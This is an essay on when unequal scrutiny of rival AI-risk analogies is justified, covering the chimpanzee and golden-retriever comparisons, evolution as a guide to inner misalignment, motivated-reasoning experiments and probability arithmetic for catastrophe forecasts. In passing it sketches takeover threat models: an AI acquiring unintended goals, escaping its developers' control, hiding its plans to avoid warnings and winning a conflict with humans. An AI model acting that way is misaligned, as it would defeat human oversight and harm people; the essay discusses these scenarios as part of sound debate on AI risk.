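# When Stricter Scrutiny of One Side's AI Analogies Is Justified

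## What an analogical argument is, and three ways to be strict with one

In an analogical argument, we reason that because a less familiar case resembles a familiar one in some respects, it may well resemble it in another. Such arguments are common in the debate over AI risk, which is about whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, for instance by pursuing goals their makers never intended. Much of that debate concerns future systems, so people compare them with things they already know. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review *AI is Like…* lists 55 such comparisons, including AI as an organism, a tool, a weapon and a trick.

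The comparison people adopt can strongly affect whether they see training an image generator as copying or as study. In copyright lawsuits, plaintiffs have called these models collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some critics of that comparison answer that the models store no such copies, and liken them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting.

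Each side of the AI risk debate accuses the other of picking apart the analogies it dislikes while letting friendly ones pass. Sometimes the critic does have a double standard, but unequal treatment can also be justified. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of how analogical arguments work and what being strict with one involves.

### Source, target and the differences that count

An analogical argument uses a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The philosopher Paul Bartha's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the basic form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. One of his examples is from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets may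 support life because Earth does and they resemble Earth. They also orbit the sun and take their light from it, and several of them have moons. Here Earth is the source, the other planets are the target, and life is the inferred feature. The premises could all be true even if the other planets had no life.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogical arguments in a two-column table, with the source on the left and the target on the right. She called the relations across a row horizontal, as when Earth has a moon and Mars has moons. She called the relations down a column vertical, such as any connection on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. The inference depends on the vertical relations. If the moon has nothing to do with life on Earth, Mars's moons are no evidence of life there, however similar the two planets are in having moons.

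This is why nobody can grade an analogy by counting resemblances. Bartha borrows an illustration from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, share their formal properties: everything matches itself, if one thing matches a second then the second matches the first, and two things that match a third match each other. Swans of one colour also gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do.

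Counting differences fails for the same reason. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements themselves are alike. Atoms are much smaller than the solar system, but that difference is not a flaw in the comparison between them. A difference between source and target, which philosophers call a disanalogy, matters only if it bears on the inferred feature.

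Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable analogical argument. The shared features must be causally linked to the inferred one in the source, the known differences must not include any essential property or causal relation of the source, and the similarities must be observable. Bartha rejects the last condition because it would rule out analogies in mathematics. Hesse illustrates an essential difference with heat and fluids. Physicists long used fluid flow as a guide to the theory of heat conduction, but then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so for Hesse the analogy was no longer acceptable.

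Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve other properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Franklin knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed rods, but his argument was still a good one. Bartha also objects that Hesse decided whether a difference was essential by looking only at the two cases, when the answer depends on what someone is trying to infer.

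Bartha's own account has two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so there must be no critical disanalogy. For example, one might argue that because the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test this argument, Bartha would write out the proof for rectangles, list what it uses, and check whether anything on the list is known to have no counterpart in three dimensions. He would ignore any other differences between rectangles and boxes.

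A difference between the two things being compared can even strengthen an analogical argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is very cold, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. Yet the microbes make a better case for life on ancient Mars, because cold works against life.

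The philosopher John Norton has argued that no general schema separates good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on local facts about the cases, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal schema. Deciding whether a difference bears on the inferred feature takes knowledge of the subject and judgement, and in a dispute as heated as the one over AI, a person's judgement can lean towards the answer they wanted.

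### Two pairs of rival analogies

On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Even if the animal is charming and its keepers do everything right, it could tear someone's face off as an adult. She recalled stories of people who lived with a chimpanzee for years until something frightened it and it killed the person who had raised it. The analogy is meant to show that good behaviour during training may reveal little about what an AI will do once it is powerful. Cotra's worry was about goals. She said a chimpanzee probably understands physical objects much as people do but has impulses that people don't share.

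In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) complained about selective use of such comparisons and asked why Cotra had not picked a golden retriever. A retriever is also a non-human animal that people raise at home, and it usually grows up gentle. The comparison suggests that people can shape a mind quite unlike their own into something they can trust.

The obvious difference between the two animals is that people have bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, for temperament over many generations. This difference bears on the inferred feature, the adult animal's disposition, so which animal is the better source depends on whether AI training resembles breeding for temperament. Developers do select for agreeable behaviour, but whether this also selects for agreeable motives is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Neither side can therefore assume that its own animal is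 the better source.

The second pair starts from human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction for as long as our ancestors existed, yet it produced people who use contraception. Nate Soares, whom Barnett quotes, says that optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on genes, including through relatives) did not make humans who aim at fitness in their own thinking. For AI, the lesson would be that a training process can select strongly for one thing and produce a system that has a different goal, which researchers call inner misalignment.

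Barnett instead compares AI training to learning within one human life. People learn throughout their lives from rewards and from errors in their predictions, and they acquire much of what they value this way. If AI training is more like that, an AI's goals might be fairly close to what its trainers reward. Quintin Pope draws the same contrast in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), arguing that evolution is a bad analogy for the growth of AI capabilities.

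Pope's objection is a good test of relevance, because people draw more than one conclusion from evolution. Soares uses the analogy to argue both that AI abilities will leap suddenly and that a system's goals will differ from what training selects for. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* sets out Pope's reply about the leap. Pope argues that human abilities shot up because culture began to preserve what individuals had learned in their lifetimes. He thinks AI systems already keep what earlier ones learned, so they can't make a sudden gain by starting to do so. If he is right about why humans leapt ahead, and that mechanism has no counterpart in AI, then evolution is no guide to how fast AI will improve.

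If both conditions hold, that is a critical disanalogy in Bartha's terms for the inference about speed. It does very little to weaken the contraception point, which concerns goals. Pope has a separate objection closer to goals, which Barnett quotes. He argues that ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, so they don't show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change. Someone who doesn't separate these objections can wrongly conclude that one successful objection defeats every use of the analogy.

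### Looking harder, asking more, discounting

It is fair to point out a real flaw in an analogy. Cotra rejected the comparison of AI with Google Maps because people designed Google Maps and wrote the code that determines what it does, whereas AI developers run a search procedure whose product they don't fully understand. That difference directly affects whether a system will do what its makers intended, and Barnett agrees that the analogy is bad. The complaint about unequal scrutiny concerns how a critic treats the other analogies, and "scrutiny" here can mean any of three things.

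A critic can look harder, spending more effort on finding flaws in an argument. A critic can ask more, requiring the argument to meet a higher standard before accepting it or acting on it. Or a critic can discount, giving the argument less evidential weight than its content earns. An analogy with a critical disanalogy earns little weight, so giving it little weight is not discounting it.

Suppose an official has two memos about whether to allow the release of an AI system. One argues by analogy with chimpanzees that she should block it, and the other argues by analogy with retrievers that she should allow it. Suppose also that the two arguments are equally good.

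She might spend a day on the chimpanzee memo, calling primatologists, and twenty minutes on the other. She finds no serious problems in the chimpanzee memo. Although she has examined it more closely, she gives both memos the same weight and holds them to the same standard.

Or she might spend an hour on each memo and conclude that they shift her view about equally, in opposite directions. But she would allow the release on an analogy alone, and she would need a second, independent line of evidence to block it. She is then asking more of the chimpanzee memo, even though she read both memos and estimated their evidence even-handedly.

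In the third version, she gives each memo an hour, sets the same standard for blocking as for allowing, and finds no more wrong with one memo than with the other. Yet she discounts the chimpanzee memo. When she writes down how much each argument has changed her view, she gives that memo half the credit she gives the other, perhaps because she finds people who talk about AI catastrophe tiresome.

These three kinds of strictness also need different reasons. If she knows a lot about dogs and nothing about chimpanzees, she has a reason to spend longer on the chimpanzee memo, but not to demand a second line of evidence, and even less reason to mark the argument down after she has checked it. If the law lets her block a release only on strong evidence, she has a reason to ask for more before blocking it, but not to treat the chimpanzee comparison as weaker evidence. Finding the authors tiresome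 doesn't justify any of the three, though it might lead her to do them.

People easily slip from one of the three kinds of strictness to another. Someone with a good reason to examine an argument more closely may come away feeling entitled to believe it less, even if the closer examination found nothing wrong.

### The isolated demand for rigor

The double standard is usually called an "isolated demand for rigor", a name that comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). Alexander takes Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who held that nobody can step into the same river twice because everything is always changing, and imagines him as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it, so it is not the same cow and the rancher has no claim to it. But when he puts his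 takings in the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him next week and hand the money back.

Alexander objects to Heraclitus applying the doubt about identity only to other people's cows. He would not object if Heraclitus lived by the doubt, gave up his possessions and became a kind of holy madman, or if he held it as wisdom and went on respecting property, his own and other people's. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies to an opponent's argument but not to their own arguments of the same kind.

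A standard may be excellent even when it is applied to only one side. Later in the essay, Alexander imagines a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When a study finds that a minimum wage helps the economy, the Czar asks for a stricter level of statistical significance. The economists meet it, and he asks for a randomized trial. They manage that too, and he begins to worry about other trials that went unpublished. Alexander agrees that each request is sensible. Then a survey of six restaurants in Ohio finds a statistically insignificant trend the other way, and the Czar declares the matter settled. His bias shows only when his demands on the economists are compared with how little he asked of the restaurant survey. In the terms above, he is mainly asking more of one side, though he also examined its methods much more closely.

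By the same reasoning, a critic who is strict with everybody is not at fault. Alexander's example is the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ but, Alexander says, criticizes everything else for the same lack of rigor. So Alexander's test is whether a critic would be equally willing to apply the argument elsewhere.

The chimpanzee and retriever arguments are "of the same kind" in that they share a form, so a critic who attacks one for being a mere analogy while relying on the other is applying a double standard. But two arguments can share a form and still differ in ways that affect how strictly each should be treated. One person may use an analogy only to show that something could happen, while another uses one to show that it won't. One conclusion may have been far less likely to begin with, or far more harmful to get wrong, and one analogy may be the only support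 its conclusion has. Critics appeal to all of these differences when accused of a double standard. Which of them justify treating the arguments differently, and does each justify examining an argument more closely, requiring more support for it, or giving it less weight?

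## The case for one standard for all analogies

One answer is that none of these differences justifies any of the three kinds of strictness. On this view, a critic should ask the same questions about every analogy, whichever side it helps, and spend equal time on the answers. Barnett argues for something close to this.

### Barnett's complaint

Barnett's January 2024 post lists ten comparisons people have used to discuss AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened building advanced AI to inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared it to nuclear weapons, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, compared it to the sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett thinks such comparisons reveal almost nothing about how real AI systems will work, yet leave people feeling that they have learned how to think about those systems.

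He also thinks that people who worry about AI risk know how to take an analogy apart, because they do it to "it's like a toaster" and "it's like Google Maps". He asks whether the chimpanzee analogy is really so much better than the Google Maps one, and why they don't examine it as rigorously. In the comments he adds that Google Maps was an easy target. Well-informed optimists such as Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Robin Hanson don't think of AI that way, so rejecting the comparison doesn't answer them.

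The comments also contain his most specific example of unequal treatment. When he compares future AI with domesticated animals, at least on forums like LessWrong, where many people worry about AI risk, he gets far more pushback than he thinks he would get for comparing it with aliens. He finds this odd, since people have plenty of experience of domesticated animals and none of aliens. He grants that domesticated animals differ from AI in ways that matter, so the pushback may be right, but he objects that it is selective. The example illustrates his complaint but is weak evidence for it, because he says he was relying on an unreliable memory and he is guessing how people would have reacted to the alien comparison.

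One reader replied that the alien comparison deserves less scrutiny because it claims less and amounts to admitting that nobody knows what AI will do. Barnett answered that "alien" also brings to mind a Hollywood creature bent on extermination, whether or not the speaker wants it to.

He would like people to replace most analogical arguments with detailed arguments about AI itself, though he makes an exception for analogies that only explain or illustrate. Critics answered that his own picture of future AI is an analogy too. He wants anyone who still uses analogies as evidence to search for every relevant example in the reference class, the set of similar cases from which they will estimate a frequency. To use animals as a guide to AI, someone would list all the species that people have raised by hand and count how many grew up safe. The list would include both the chimpanzee and the retriever,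 and neither would get extra weight for being more vivid.

The count still depends on who draws up the list. A reader objected that the retriever is a much more selective choice than the chimpanzee, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett replied that AI training looks much more like selective breeding than like taking a wild animal home. A list of all species would favour Cotra, and a list of species bred for temperament would favour Barnett. Arguing about which list to use is still some progress over arguing about which animal to pick, because other people can see a list and add to it, whereas a single example doesn't show the cases its author passed over.

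### Every comparison has differences to find

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* points out that no source is like its target in all respects, or the two would be the same thing. Its example is an argument that governments should regulate AI because AI, like cigarettes, may do more harm than good, and governments regulate cigarettes. A critic could reply that cigarettes are addictive, that they mainly harm the people who smoke them, or that they can't be used to write software. Some of these differences bear on whether to regulate and some don't, but a critic who keeps looking will eventually find one that seems to.

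This makes unequal effort misleading even when every objection is sound. Suppose the official's two memos each have five equally serious flaws, and that in every hour she finds half of the remaining ones. In twenty minutes with the retriever memo she will find about one. In an eight-hour day with the chimpanzee memo she will find practically all five. If she compares the tallies, she will conclude that the chimpanzee memo is about five times as bad, although the two are equally bad. She could correct for the time she spent on each, but most people meet analogies in podcasts and comment threads over several years and keep no record of how hard they looked for flaws.

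People also tend to stop looking for evidence once what they have supports the conclusion they want. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in a 1992 experiment, described in Decision Science News, in which participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Participants who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good to say about him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. A participant could read each card they turned over fairly and still reach a biased judgement, because their feelings about the student affected how many cards they read.

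### Both camps can claim the exception

Someone who fears AI might say that reassuring analogies deserve stricter scrutiny, because false reassurance could get everyone killed. Someone who doesn't might want stricter scrutiny of alarming analogies, because catastrophe is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary support. Both principles sound reasonable and can be applied in good faith. But if each camp applies its own, it will accept its own analogies and reject the other's, and neither will learn from the other.

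The two camps disagree about how probable an AI catastrophe is, and they use analogies to help settle that question. One camp may be right, and if a catastrophe is very improbable, the optimist has a good reason for strictness and the pessimist has a worse one. But while the probability is in dispute, neither camp can use its own estimate to justify judging the other's analogies more strictly. Courts avoid this problem because the law fixes the burden of proof before the trial. The AI debate has no judge, so in practice each side assigns the burden to the other.

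One of Barnett's readers objected to an analogy from the other side on the same grounds as the chimpanzee analogy. According to this reader, Pope and Belrose argue that aligning an AI (getting it to have the goals its makers want) is much like bringing up a human, only easier, because developers can inspect and change everything inside the system. The reader thought they had assumed the likeness without asking whether humans are born with dispositions that make them easier to bring up.

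Something similar happens in party politics. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, asked 951 American visitors to a research website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats thought Republicans were substantially more biased, and Republicans thought the reverse. If both groups took "biased" to mean "unfair to the other side's arguments", each could be right that the other was biased, but they could not both be right about which was more biased.

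### How people judge evidence they dislike

The experiments are discouraging for a critic who accepts all this but still trusts herself to notice when she is being unfair. In the best known, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied the order in which students saw the methods and the results, so that neither method always went with the same finding.

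The students saw each study's result, followed by a description of its method and criticisms of it. They then rated how well the researchers had done the study, from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty preferred the study that found deterrence, and opponents preferred the other one. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people recruited online, using the same questions, and found a similar gap. The table gives the average ratings.

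| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, Lord and colleagues | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 24 opponents, Lord and colleagues | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 50 supporters, Guess and Coppock | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| 68 opponents, Guess and Coppock | −0.56 | 2.25 |

Lord and colleagues also reported that reading the mixed evidence drove the two groups further apart. People usually remember this finding, but it has held up much less well than the unequal ratings. The students estimated their own change of mind, which is a poor way to measure it. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents alike moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarization happens but is infrequent. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) did find the unequal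 ratings again, in a series of follow-up studies that used essays on two controversial issues. So people can be unfair to a piece of evidence and still learn something from it.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used short arguments, which are closer to analogies than research studies are. Each had one premise and a conclusion. For example, one argued that governments should abolish the death penalty because it might kill innocent people. Fifty-four Michigan undergraduates rated 14 of these arguments, one on each side of seven issues. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, thought of more objections to them, and judged them weaker.

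Edwards and Smith explain this by how people search their memories. Anyone who reads an argument automatically recalls some of what they already believe about the subject. They deliberately search for material to use against the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs, and this search takes time. On this explanation, people can be biased without wanting to be unfair or even caring much, although Edwards and Smith found that emotional conviction affected the size and form of the bias. A reader who recalls six objections to the chimpanzee analogy and none to the retriever analogy may honestly report that the chimpanzee analogy has more wrong with it, without realising that she never searched for objections to the other.

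Trying to be fair doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They edited arguments from groups such as the National Rifle Association to be similar in length and complexity. They repeatedly told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

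Students with strong views still rated their own side's arguments as stronger, and so did the third of the students who knew most about politics. The least knowledgeable third and those with weak views showed little or no such gap overall. The researchers also secretly timed the students. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on an opposing argument, but those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50 per cent. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked for the students' thoughts, and almost all the thoughts about opposing arguments were criticisms.

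In another task the students could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70 to 75 per cent of the time. On gun control, for example, knowledgeable opponents of stricter laws opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

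Taber and Lodge conclude that people try hard to be fair-minded but often fail. Some of these students, who were there for course credit, may not have tried very hard. But the effect of knowledge should worry anyone who expects expertise to protect them from bias. The people who argue about AI analogies in public mostly have strong views and know a lot about the subject. In these experiments such people, who had more material to object with, were the least even-handed.

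### Motive or prior belief?

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments of this general kind, with over 18,000 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how highly they rated it. The effect is modest and would account for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. It was about the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

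It is harder to say whether this counts as bias. Someone can rate two studies with the same method differently because she wants one of them to be right, or because what she already knows makes one of them more likely to be wrong. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the death penalty deters murder, and she thinks that studies of a certain kind get the right answer 80 per cent of the time. In 100 cases like this, she would expect the penalty to deter in 90 and not in 10. Studies would wrongly find no deterrence in 18 of the 90, and rightly find none in 8 of the 10. So 18 of the 26 studies that find no deterrence would be mistaken (69 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 that find deterrence (about 3 per cent). She therefore has good reason to be more suspicious of the study that disagrees with her, even if she doesn't care how the question turns out. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has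 defended a version of this unequal suspicion.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost made this objection to the meta-analysis, arguing that the experiments measure rational updating on prior beliefs. Ditto and colleagues had already admitted that such explanations are very hard to rule out completely. They had tried to make them less plausible by including only experiments in which the two versions of the information matched closely and participants judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study's method, rather than just giving their opinion afterwards. In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), they added that most scientists and laypeople regard the experiments as demonstrations of bias. This point is weak, since the majority might be making the mistake that Baron and Jost describe.

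The matching rule also excluded Taber and Lodge's experiments because the arguments on the two sides differed too much in content. AI analogies have the same problem. Nobody can make a chimpanzee argument and a retriever argument that are identical except for the side they help, so a person who rates one below the other may just have noticed that it is worse.

Other researchers have strengthened the objection. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that two groups who move further apart after reading the same evidence may have evaluated it without bias. Bullock (2007) shows that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, is compatible with a lot of partisan disagreement, and therefore concludes that following the theorem is a poor test of whether somebody reasons well. By contrast, the experiments in *When Beliefs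 Yield* suggest that people resist unwelcome evidence partly to protect their sense of who they are, which prior belief alone would not explain.

The experiments therefore don't show how much of the unequal treatment is motivated. They still support a single standard, though less directly than people often suppose. An honest sceptic with a well-founded prior and a partisan protecting her opinions would both spend longer on the opposing argument, find more wrong with it and rate it lower, and both would probably feel they had been fair. If a critic can't tell by introspection which of the two she is, she has reason to treat both sides' analogies alike, even if that sometimes means ignoring a good prior.

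### The same standard can give different verdicts

A single standard can still rate some analogies above others. In Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak goes through comparisons from several camps, including people who think AI is overrated and people who fear it. He tests each comparison in roughly the same way, asking in what respect it is true and whether it leaves out something that matters.

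Barak starts with "stochastic parrot", a phrase used by some critics who say that language models merely stitch together bits of text they have seen. He grants that it fits how developers train these models, which is to predict text. But the largest version of the language model GPT-3 was only slightly better at this than one with about a thirteenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It gave the next piece of text a probability of roughly 17.7 per cent, against 14 per cent for the smaller one. On three-digit subtraction, the larger model scored 94.2 per cent and the smaller one 9.2. So describing the models as text predictors misses the abilities that Barak thinks matter most.

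He is less critical of the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He thinks it illustrates the danger well and disagrees only about how likely that danger is. He doubts that most AIs will be like individual creatures, as the idea of AI as a new species suggests, though he is sure that some AI eventually will be. He is just as ready to question his own favourite comparison, between training AI models and human learning. It suggests that models should benefit greatly from a curriculum that starts with easy material, but he has yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do.

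The same holds for the two analogies that Barnett began with. A critic can ask of both whether the source acquired its behavior in a way similar to how an AI does. Google Maps fails this test, for the reason Cotra gave. Whether the chimpanzee passes depends on how closely AI training resembles breeding, which nobody has settled. A critic who rejects Google Maps but keeps the chimpanzee as an open possibility has applied the same standard to both. Anyone who accuses her of a double standard has to examine how she reached her verdicts, not just count them.

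A single standard can demand more of one argument than of another. A town's building code may require stronger walls for a hospital than for a garden shed, and this isn't a double standard as long as every hospital has to meet the same requirement. In science, the usual ideal is that researchers judge every claim by impersonal criteria. MacCoun (1998) makes the related point in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* that not every bias in how people interpret research breaks the norms of good reasoning.

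People who defend unequal scrutiny of AI analogies can therefore accept much of Barnett's complaint. They need a rule based on features of the argument, such as what it claims or how much harm a mistake would do, and never on which side it supports. They also have to apply the rule when it requires stricter scrutiny of their own analogies.

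## Showing that something can happen and showing that it will not

Such a rule could depend partly on how much an argument claims. To show that a wine glass can break in the dishwasher, it is enough to find a similar glass that did. To show that the glass will survive the year, someone has to consider every way it might break. Fifty similar glasses that came out of the dishwasher whole are good evidence about dishwashers, but they are no evidence about whether a cat will knock the glass off a table.

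Arguments about AI differ in the same way. "Training could give an AI goals that nobody intended" is a possibility claim, and one good precedent can support it. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" is a reassurance claim. An analogy that supports it has to hold for every way a catastrophe could happen, or other arguments have to rule out the ways it doesn't cover.

In *Similarity and Possibility* (2017), the philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes proposes that we know something could happen to a thing, even though it hasn't, by extrapolating from what has happened to similar things. She doesn't extend this to necessities, or what must be the case, and in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (2023) she argues that some of the method's limits count in its favor. "This cannot happen" is a claim about what must be the case, so similar cases would not establish it in the same way. Reassurance claims are usually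 weaker, since they deny only that a harm will happen or that it is likely enough to matter. But they share some of the difficulty, because cases in which nothing went wrong may not include the circumstances in which something would.

### Four grades of claim

People in the AI debate make claims of at least four strengths, so "can" and "will" are too coarse to distinguish them. The weakest claim is that something is logically possible, meaning that it involves no contradiction. A toaster that plots against its owner is possible in this sense. A stronger claim is that something could happen by a mechanism that the target could have. The third is that something is likely, and the strongest is that it is almost certain. Philosophers divide possibility more finely. *The Epistemology of Modality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, separates physical, technological and practical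 possibility. Four grades are enough here, and both camps make claims of every grade.

| Grade | From people who fear AI | From people who don't | What an analogy must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | An AI could turn on its makers | An AI could stay loyal for ever | A story without contradictions |
| Possible by a mechanism the target could have | Training can produce unintended goals, as evolution did | Training can produce good values, as upbringing does | One real case whose mechanism AI could share |
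| Likely | AI will probably have unintended goals | AI will probably have the goals its trainers want | Reason to think AI resembles this source more than its rivals |
| Almost certain | No available method of alignment will work | Catastrophe is too unlikely to matter | A match in every respect that could change the outcome |

Bartha makes a similar point about analogies in general in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. At one extreme, an analogy can come close to proof. For example, engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water flowing through a system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. At the other extreme, an analogy may establish only that a hypothesis is minimally plausible, meaning that people have some reason to take it seriously and investigate it, though it may still be improbable.

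Bartha's example is Darwin, who compared natural selection with the work of animal and plant breeders. In a letter of 1860, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin wrote that this analogy, along with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable in some "very slight degree". He then asked whether natural selection could explain a large number of facts. Some scholars dispute this reading, but the procedure makes sense whether or not Darwin followed it. The breeders showed that selection can change a species, but he needed other evidence that this had happened in nature.

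Barnett says that the chimpanzee analogy works well if Cotra only meant to convey the logical possibility of misalignment, and that the analogy with human evolution does the same for inner misalignment. But he objects to using them to show that misalignment is plausible. He seems to use "plausible" in a stronger sense than Bartha's minimal plausibility, closer to "likely".

He concedes slightly too little. A science fiction story would be enough to show that misalignment is logically possible. Evolution really happened, so it can support a claim of the second grade if AI training could produce unintended goals in the same way.

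Critics of the evolution analogy often reply that AI developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They can decide what they want an AI to value, think of situations in which it might go wrong, and train it on those situations. This is a strong reason to think that unintended goals are less likely in AI than in humans, but it hardly counts against the claim that they can arise. To rule them out, the critic would also have to argue that developers will think of every situation that matters.

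### Five routes and five steps

Some arithmetic shows how much harder the stronger claims are to support. Suppose there are five routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping somebody make a pathogen. For each route, an optimist has an argument that it is closed, and she is 90 per cent sure of that argument. If the five are independent, the probability that all the routes are closed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

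There is therefore a 41 per cent chance that her case for reassurance is wrong about at least one route. That isn't the probability of catastrophe, because an AI might never take an open route. Being 59 per cent sure that all five routes are closed is enough for her to say that there probably won't be a catastrophe, but not that the danger is too small to matter. To be 90 per cent sure that all five are closed, she would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each.

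The same arithmetic helps possibility claims. Someone who wants to show that training can produce unintended goals might have five independent precedents, each with an even chance of carrying over to AI. She needs only one to carry over, and the probability that at least one does is about 97 per cent.

Forecasts of disaster don't have this advantage. Suppose a pessimist thinks that companies will build an AI far more capable than people, that it will make its own plans, that these plans will conflict with human interests, that early warnings won't make anyone stop, and that the AI will win the resulting conflict. If each step is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the forecast is only 59 per cent likely. To be 95 per cent sure of disaster by this path, he would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each step.

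Both calculations depend on how the steps are related. If the pessimist took the earlier steps into account when judging each later one, 59 per cent is correct however closely the steps are connected. But he might have judged each step separately, and the steps could tend to happen together. For example, an AI capable enough to win a conflict may also be capable enough to hide its plans, so that people get no warning. If five steps are each 90 per cent likely when judged separately, the probability that all five happen can be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. It is 90 per cent if the steps all happen or fail together, and 50 per cent if no two of them ever fail together.

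The same limits apply to the optimist's five routes. If she thinks all five are closed because developers will always be able to switch the system off, then the routes will be open or closed together, and she can be 90 per cent sure that all five are closed. More often, routes share only some of their risk. If half of each route's 10 per cent chance of being open came from one shared failure that would open all five, and the rest came from independent failures, she could be about 72 per cent sure that all five were closed.

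These calculations are easy to abuse. An optimist can make a disaster look unlikely by dividing it into twenty steps and giving each a probability of 90 per cent, even though some steps follow almost automatically from others. A pessimist can make a claim of safety look implausible by listing the same route to disaster under several names. Anyone who uses the arithmetic should explain why each item on the list is a separate way for the claim to fail.

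Showing that a catastrophe will not happen is also easier than the number of routes to it suggests, because each route usually has several steps and an optimist needs to rule out only one of them. If she has two independent arguments against a route, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is right. With two such arguments against each of five independent routes, she could be 95 per cent sure that none of the five would lead to catastrophe. Physicists argued in roughly this way that a particle accelerator would not destroy the Earth.

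### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The European physics laboratory CERN designed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to smash protons together with a total energy of 14 trillion electronvolts, considerably more than any earlier accelerator. Before CERN switched it on in 2008, some people worried that the collisions might create something that would destroy the planet. CERN asked five physicists to review the question, and their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) starts from an analogy with cosmic rays, fast particles that constantly hit the Earth from space.

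"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" calculates that a cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of at least 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match an LHC collision when it hits a proton at rest. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least that much energy have struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over its planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already repeated the LHC's programme on the Earth about a hundred thousand times without destroying it. They have done so about a billion times on the Sun, which has a larger surface.

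The comparison with cosmic rays is an unusually good reassurance analogy. Cosmic rays and the LHC produce the same kind of event, many of the natural collisions are more violent than the artificial ones, and an enormous number of natural collisions have already happened. The analogy also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, because if such collisions could do something terrible by an unknown mechanism, they should have done it long ago. It rules out most of the ways the LHC could cause harm, so the physicists had to examine separately only those that might depend on a difference between cosmic rays and the LHC.

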